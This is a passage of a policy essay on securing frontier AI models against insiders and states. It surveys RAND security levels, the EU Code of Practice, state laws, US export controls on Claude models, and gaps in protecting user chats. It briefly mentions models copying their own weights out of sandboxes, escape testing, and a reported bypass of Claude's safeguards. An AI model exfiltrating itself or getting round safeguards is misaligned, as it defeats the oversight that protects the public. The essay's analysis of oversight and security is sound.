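Research would slow down too, including research on safety. Popular tools for studying a model's internal workings need full access to the weights, which even SL3 rules out. Under the SL5 Standard, a researcher with a new idea about why a model was behaving strangely would have to wait for someone to test and sign the code needed to check it. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping each enclave in one building might prevent companies from training a model across several sites. These drawbacks are a good reason to apply SL5 only to the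 most capable models and leave weaker ones on ordinary systems.

Secrecy also concentrates power, which is a harder problem. If only a few dozen people can use a company's most capable model, outsiders will struggle to learn what they are using it for. The two-person rule restrains a lone employee, but it does much less if the company's leaders agree to misuse the model. RAND's channel for reporting executives to the authorities would help, as would protection for whistleblowers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at level 2. A company could also give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the secure area. Relying on government help with vetting and hardware creates a related problem, because it would give the company's own government more influence over the model.

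Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any company could withstand an attack by a leading state. Past breaches support their doubt, since attackers have broken into US intelligence agencies, which have far more experience keeping secrets than AI companies do. Vetting is an especially weak defense against a state that has years to place or recruit someone.

A company could get most of the benefit of better security well before SL5. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Once a company reaches SL4, a state that wants its weights would probably have to use a top-priority operation, and might decide to use it on something else.

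This favours building up to SL4 while keeping SL5 possible. Chip designers need to know about security features years before a chip goes on sale, and shielding is much easier to plan into a new building than to add to a finished one. A company that waits until a state is trying to steal its model will be too late to reach SL5, and preparing now still leaves it free to decide later that SL5 isn't worth it.

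## Laws, orders and bills on securing AI models

RAND's security levels are only advice. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union required an AI company to meet one. Most existing laws on securing AI models make companies describe how they protect model weights. Few cover insiders in detail, and almost none protects what users ask.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it protects | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
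|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most capable models that signed it | Weights and, to some extent, outputs | The European Commission's AI Office | In use; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most capable models | Weights | State attorney general | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Weights | State attorney general and a new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
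| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon's AI suppliers | Weights, code and development methods | The Pentagon | Law, but depends on rules the Pentagon writes |
| January 2025 export control | Anyone sending certain weights abroad | Weights | Commerce Department | Not enforced |
| June 2026 export control letter | Anthropic | Use of two Claude models | Commerce Department | Withdrawn on 30 June |
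| June 2026 order on early government access | Developers that volunteer | Models under review | Not public | Rules reportedly finished in August but unpublished |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Model safety | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Developers of advanced models | Mainly the public, from dangerous models | A new regulator | Proposals |

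### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has the most detailed list of measures against insiders. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and a company can show that it complies by following a Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

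According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, order a recall, or fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by independent experts, assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

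A signatory first sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outsiders. Foreign states are covered only as "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't specify how skilled or well supported an insider the company must stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 standard. A company could probably put a similar exclusion in its security goal and argue that it had still covered insiders, but it would have to explain this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

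The Code then lists security measures and the purpose of each. A company can swap most of them for something else that serves the same purpose. These are the ones that bear most directly on insiders:

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might get, access to unreleased weights | Catches some applicants with false histories, but not people who turn later |
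| Limits on how many people can reach the weights without going through hardened software | Leaves fewer people worth recruiting |
| A review of who has access at least every six months | Removes permissions that people kept from old jobs |
| A register of every stored copy, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Can expose a theft while it is happening |
| Inspections of data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people or devices | Can find hidden hardware |
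| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | May reveal poisoned data |
| Training for staff in recognising and reporting insider threats | Makes it likelier that a colleague speaks up |
| Periodic integrity tests of staff | Shows whether people follow the rules when someone tempts them to break them |

The list is sensible, but nearly all of it concerns weights. A register of weight copies would not have helped against Linwei Ding, who took design documents from Google rather than weights. The inspections are meant for places with systems that hold the weights, so they would probably not cover a meeting room like the one at OpenAI.

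The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider. Companies have to run models in sandboxes, which are closed environments that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out.

Outputs get less attention. A company has to check its training data and include the system prompt in the report it gives the AI Office before releasing a model. This gives the AI Office a reference copy. However, the company only has to update the report when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for its most capable models if they have changed. A line that an insider added to the prompt for one afternoon would probably never appear in the report.

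The Code exempts a model from its security commitment once anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would do better to download the stronger model, but much less sense for sabotage. If someone alters the older model that the shipyard lawyer still uses, the availability of a better one elsewhere doesn't help the lawyer.

Companies must give the AI Office their report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The report covers the security goal, the measures in place and how far they match recognised guidance. The European Commission gives RAND's 2024 report on model weights as an example of such guidance. A company must get an outside security review only if it lacks the expertise to do its own. If weights leak in a serious breach, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning of the breach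 or reasonably suspecting it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

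This wording explicitly covers insiders, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. But the law sets no minimum security standard. A company that described weak security and then practised it would probably comply with this part of the law, though it might damage its reputation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework.

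The law doesn't define "unreleased". Anyone can pay to use Claude, but its weights have never been available for download, so they most naturally count as unreleased. On a narrower reading, the duty would end when a company launched its product, which would leave out the models people use.

California's incident-reporting rules are much weaker than Europe's on espionage. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign agent who copied the weights would normally cause neither. A company based in California might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days without ever having to report it to its own state government.

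New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law, including in how it treats unreleased weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

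### The Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, the supply chain, tampering and theft. The framework applies to a model's weights, its source code and the methods behind it, including the algorithmic insights that California's law leaves out. Section 1512 calls for a policy on the AI the Pentagon itself uses, with protection against altered models and leaked data.

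An AI company has to comply with either section only if the Pentagon puts the requirements in the company's contract. The rules may therefore not apply to Anthropic, whose foreign staff the Pentagon cited as a risk, as long as the Pentagon keeps Claude out of its systems.

### Deemed exports

Export controls can restrict insiders more directly because some apply inside a company's offices. An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission to another country. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Letting someone read a document or hear an explanation can count as a release.

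Suppose a company's training code needs a licence for export to China but not to Canada, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa is about to join the training team. She counts as a foreign person, unlike US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, so showing her the code would be an export to China and the company would need a licence first. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, showing her the code would be an export to Canada and wouldn't need a licence, even though her relatives in China and any pressure on them would be the same.

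The rule is therefore a crude defence against foreign agents. It would not have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, who was a US citizen. But it does make a company find out who can open its controlled files, which is useful whatever those people's nationality.

It also applies only to technology that the government controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list for the first time, with the rule known as the AI diffusion rule. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls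 to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The lost rule probably affected cloud companies that wanted to store weights abroad more than it affected foreign agents. Foreign agents would not have applied for a licence, and copying a developer's weights was already a crime.

### The order that took two Claude models offline

A year later the same administration used export controls on AI more aggressively than its predecessor had. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports by one company need a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. That included foreign nationals employed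 by Anthropic in the United States.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who bypassed the safeguards could use the models to search for unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models.

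The government restricted foreign nationals' access reportedly because it was worried about what users could get the models to do, not because an employee might be a spy. The letter applied to Anthropic's foreign staff because it covered every foreign person. For two weeks, it barred those without a licence from working on models that the company was under pressure to fix.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for those employees, and for certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. This let Anthropic's foreign staff return to one of its most capable models, apparently including Chinese citizens, since Mayer Brown mentions no exception for them. In March the Pentagon had told a court that Anthropic's Chinese employees added to the risk of using Claude. The Pentagon and Lutnick's department were answering different questions, but it seems unlikely that both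 considered these employees a serious danger.

The export controls ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the models no longer needed a licence for a "deemed export or deemed reexport" either.

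Withdrawing the letter didn't settle whether Commerce had the power to send it. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives answers, not weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce concluded that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

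S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to. The lack of review made the order quick, but it also meant that nobody outside Commerce had to consider how it would affect Anthropic's own engineers.

If using a model can be an export, AI companies may need to know the nationality of their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. Checking nationality would create a new insider risk, because a company that collected passports would hold a list linking each user's legal name and citizenship to their conversations. That list would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for its country's exiles.

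### Government review before release

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order on a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The order doesn't create a licensing system, but companies had a good reason to volunteer after seeing Anthropic lose two products overnight.

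Under the terms that have leaked, companies would hold submitted models in high-security environments with detailed access logs during a 30-day review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios, as quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Fortune interprets this to mean that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of its model while the government evaluated it.

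If that is right, it is one of very few American measures that would directly limit what employees can do with a model. But the limits would apply only during the review, so an insider could copy the weights a week before it started or a week after it ended. They could also keep out honest researchers who might notice something wrong with the model in its last month before release. Meanwhile, government evaluators would gain access, giving a foreign service more people to approach.

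### The White House Accord

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the administration's next step, a White House Accord with AI companies, as a way of working with them instead of regulating them. Six companies signed it in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run models from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

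The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Jerusalem Post also covered the meeting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
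| December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

None of these commitments mentions insiders, weights or users' queries. The minimum standards could cover all three, but each company apparently writes its own standards. As Stan points out, the companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

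An auditor could do a lot to reduce insider risk if the company allowed it. They could pick 50 occasions when staff opened a user's conversation and ask to see the reason for each, or ask for a list of everyone who can copy the model weights and check how many still need that access. Either test would take days. An auditor who read only the company's written policies would have found little wrong at Twitter in 2015, since both employees accused of spying had signed a promise to protect user data.

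Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One vice chair is Emil Michael, whose declarations supported the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore end up discussing its internal controls with an official on the other side of its lawsuit, and it has an incentive to tell him as little as it can.

### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals on advanced AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their rules on model weights where those were stricter.

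Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on those powers to evaluate and block models, and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

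As Transformer describes them, all three are mainly about what a model might do rather than what an employee might do. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could still help, because someone who works in the building can see whether a company follows its own policies. But they would also be insiders. An evaluator who moved between companies would learn the secrets of several and be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than almost any employee of a single company. It would be safer to assign each evaluator to one company at a time and to restrict access to the weights to tests that require it.

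No bill or congressional inquiry seems to have followed the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, which the US Department of Justice announced on 13 October. The next day, Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported on a letter from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, but there is no sign that the arrest prompted it. The senators wanted federal safety standards and independent testing of models, including tests of whether a model can get out of its sandbox, but these measures wouldn't help anyone find a recorder behind a television.

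Congress has spent more effort on distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, than on insider spying. Two other bills address distillation. Many companies were victims of distillation and asked for help, whereas a company that discovers a spy on its staff may prefer not to discuss it.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The unpublished June framework drew the sharpest complaints about secrecy. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government's reason was unclear, but it may have been national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts.

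Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret. If a company announced that copying more than 10 gigabytes of weights in a day sets off an alarm, a thief would stay below that limit. Publishing the position of cameras or the names of the people who hold keys would also help a thief.

But that argument applies to only part of a security plan. It helps outsiders a lot to know that two people must approve every copy of the weights, that the company reviews permissions twice a year, or that staff can report a suspicious executive to someone outside, because they can then ask whether the company does these things. Knowing this would help an attacker very little. The administration kept even the general requirements private, which also left companies unsure what they were. Fortune found that some developers of open models weren't sure whether they could submit a model at all.

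California lets companies redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. In Europe, companies give nearly everything to the AI Office, which is bound by confidentiality rules. The European approach seems better for insider risk because the most important details are often ones a company can't safely publish. It gives an independent reader a chance to notice if a company's security goal leaves out state-backed insiders.

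The AI Office would become an attractive target because it will hold descriptions of the defences, and by implication the gaps, of almost every leading developer outside China that sells in Europe. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with technical specialists from the kinds of places where AI companies also recruit. The Office would need to vet these staff and limit what each can read, much as it expects the companies to do.

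This risk is probably still worth taking. Twitter learned about Ali Alzabarah from intelligence officials, and Google learned about Ding's start-up from an outside tip, after their own checks had failed. An outside reviewer with access to the companies' logs might have asked questions earlier.

Whistleblowers also provide scrutiny, but the law protects them unevenly. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company is that it doesn't punish staff who take reasonable concerns about serious risks to the authorities. Its drafters still thought European protection had gaps and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous reports.

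California protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. An employee who went to METR, the outside evaluator at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, would have a weak claim under this law because METR is not one of those recipients. This limit is reasonable given the risk of foreign agents, since a spy could also pretend to be consulting an outside expert.

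### What the laws leave out

Users' conversations get far less protection than weights. The Code's measures for secure storage, access reviews and background checks all apply to model parameters, and the security clauses in the California and New York laws concern weights. The reported terms of the June framework cover submitted models, and the Accord's published deadlines concern model safety.

Suppose a support worker at an AI company looks up the chats of 50 exiles and sends the chats to the government the exiles fled. The company would have nothing to report under SB 53, because no model weights were transferred and the model works as it should. It might have to report the breach under the EU Code if the breach counted as a serious incident, but the Code requires the model to have been involved, and the model's only connection to this breach is that the exiles had chatted with it.

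General privacy law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's data protection regulation, companies have to secure personal data and usually have to tell a regulator about a breach within 72 hours. If the breach puts people at high risk, as it could the exiles, the company has to tell them too. But the regulation covers only personal data. In the shipyard lawyer's draft contract, it would protect a few names but not the prices, delivery dates or penalties.

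The nearest American equivalent is a Justice Department rule on sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025. It restricts employment and supplier agreements that would give certain people connected with China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' health, financial, location or similar data. Unusually, it directly addresses the risk of a foreign government reaching data through someone's job. But the data it covers doesn't include chatbot conversations as such, and the rule generally doesn't apply to foreign citizens living in the United States, such as Alzabarah, who worked in San Francisco.

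Lawmakers could better protect stored conversations by extending to them most of what the Code requires for weights: a register of where copies are kept, a review every six months of who can open them, alerts for unusual copying and tests of the staff with access. They could also require companies to tell users when an employee has opened their conversations, after a delay if there is a genuine investigation. An exile who had never contacted customer support would know something was wrong if she learned that someone there had read her chats.
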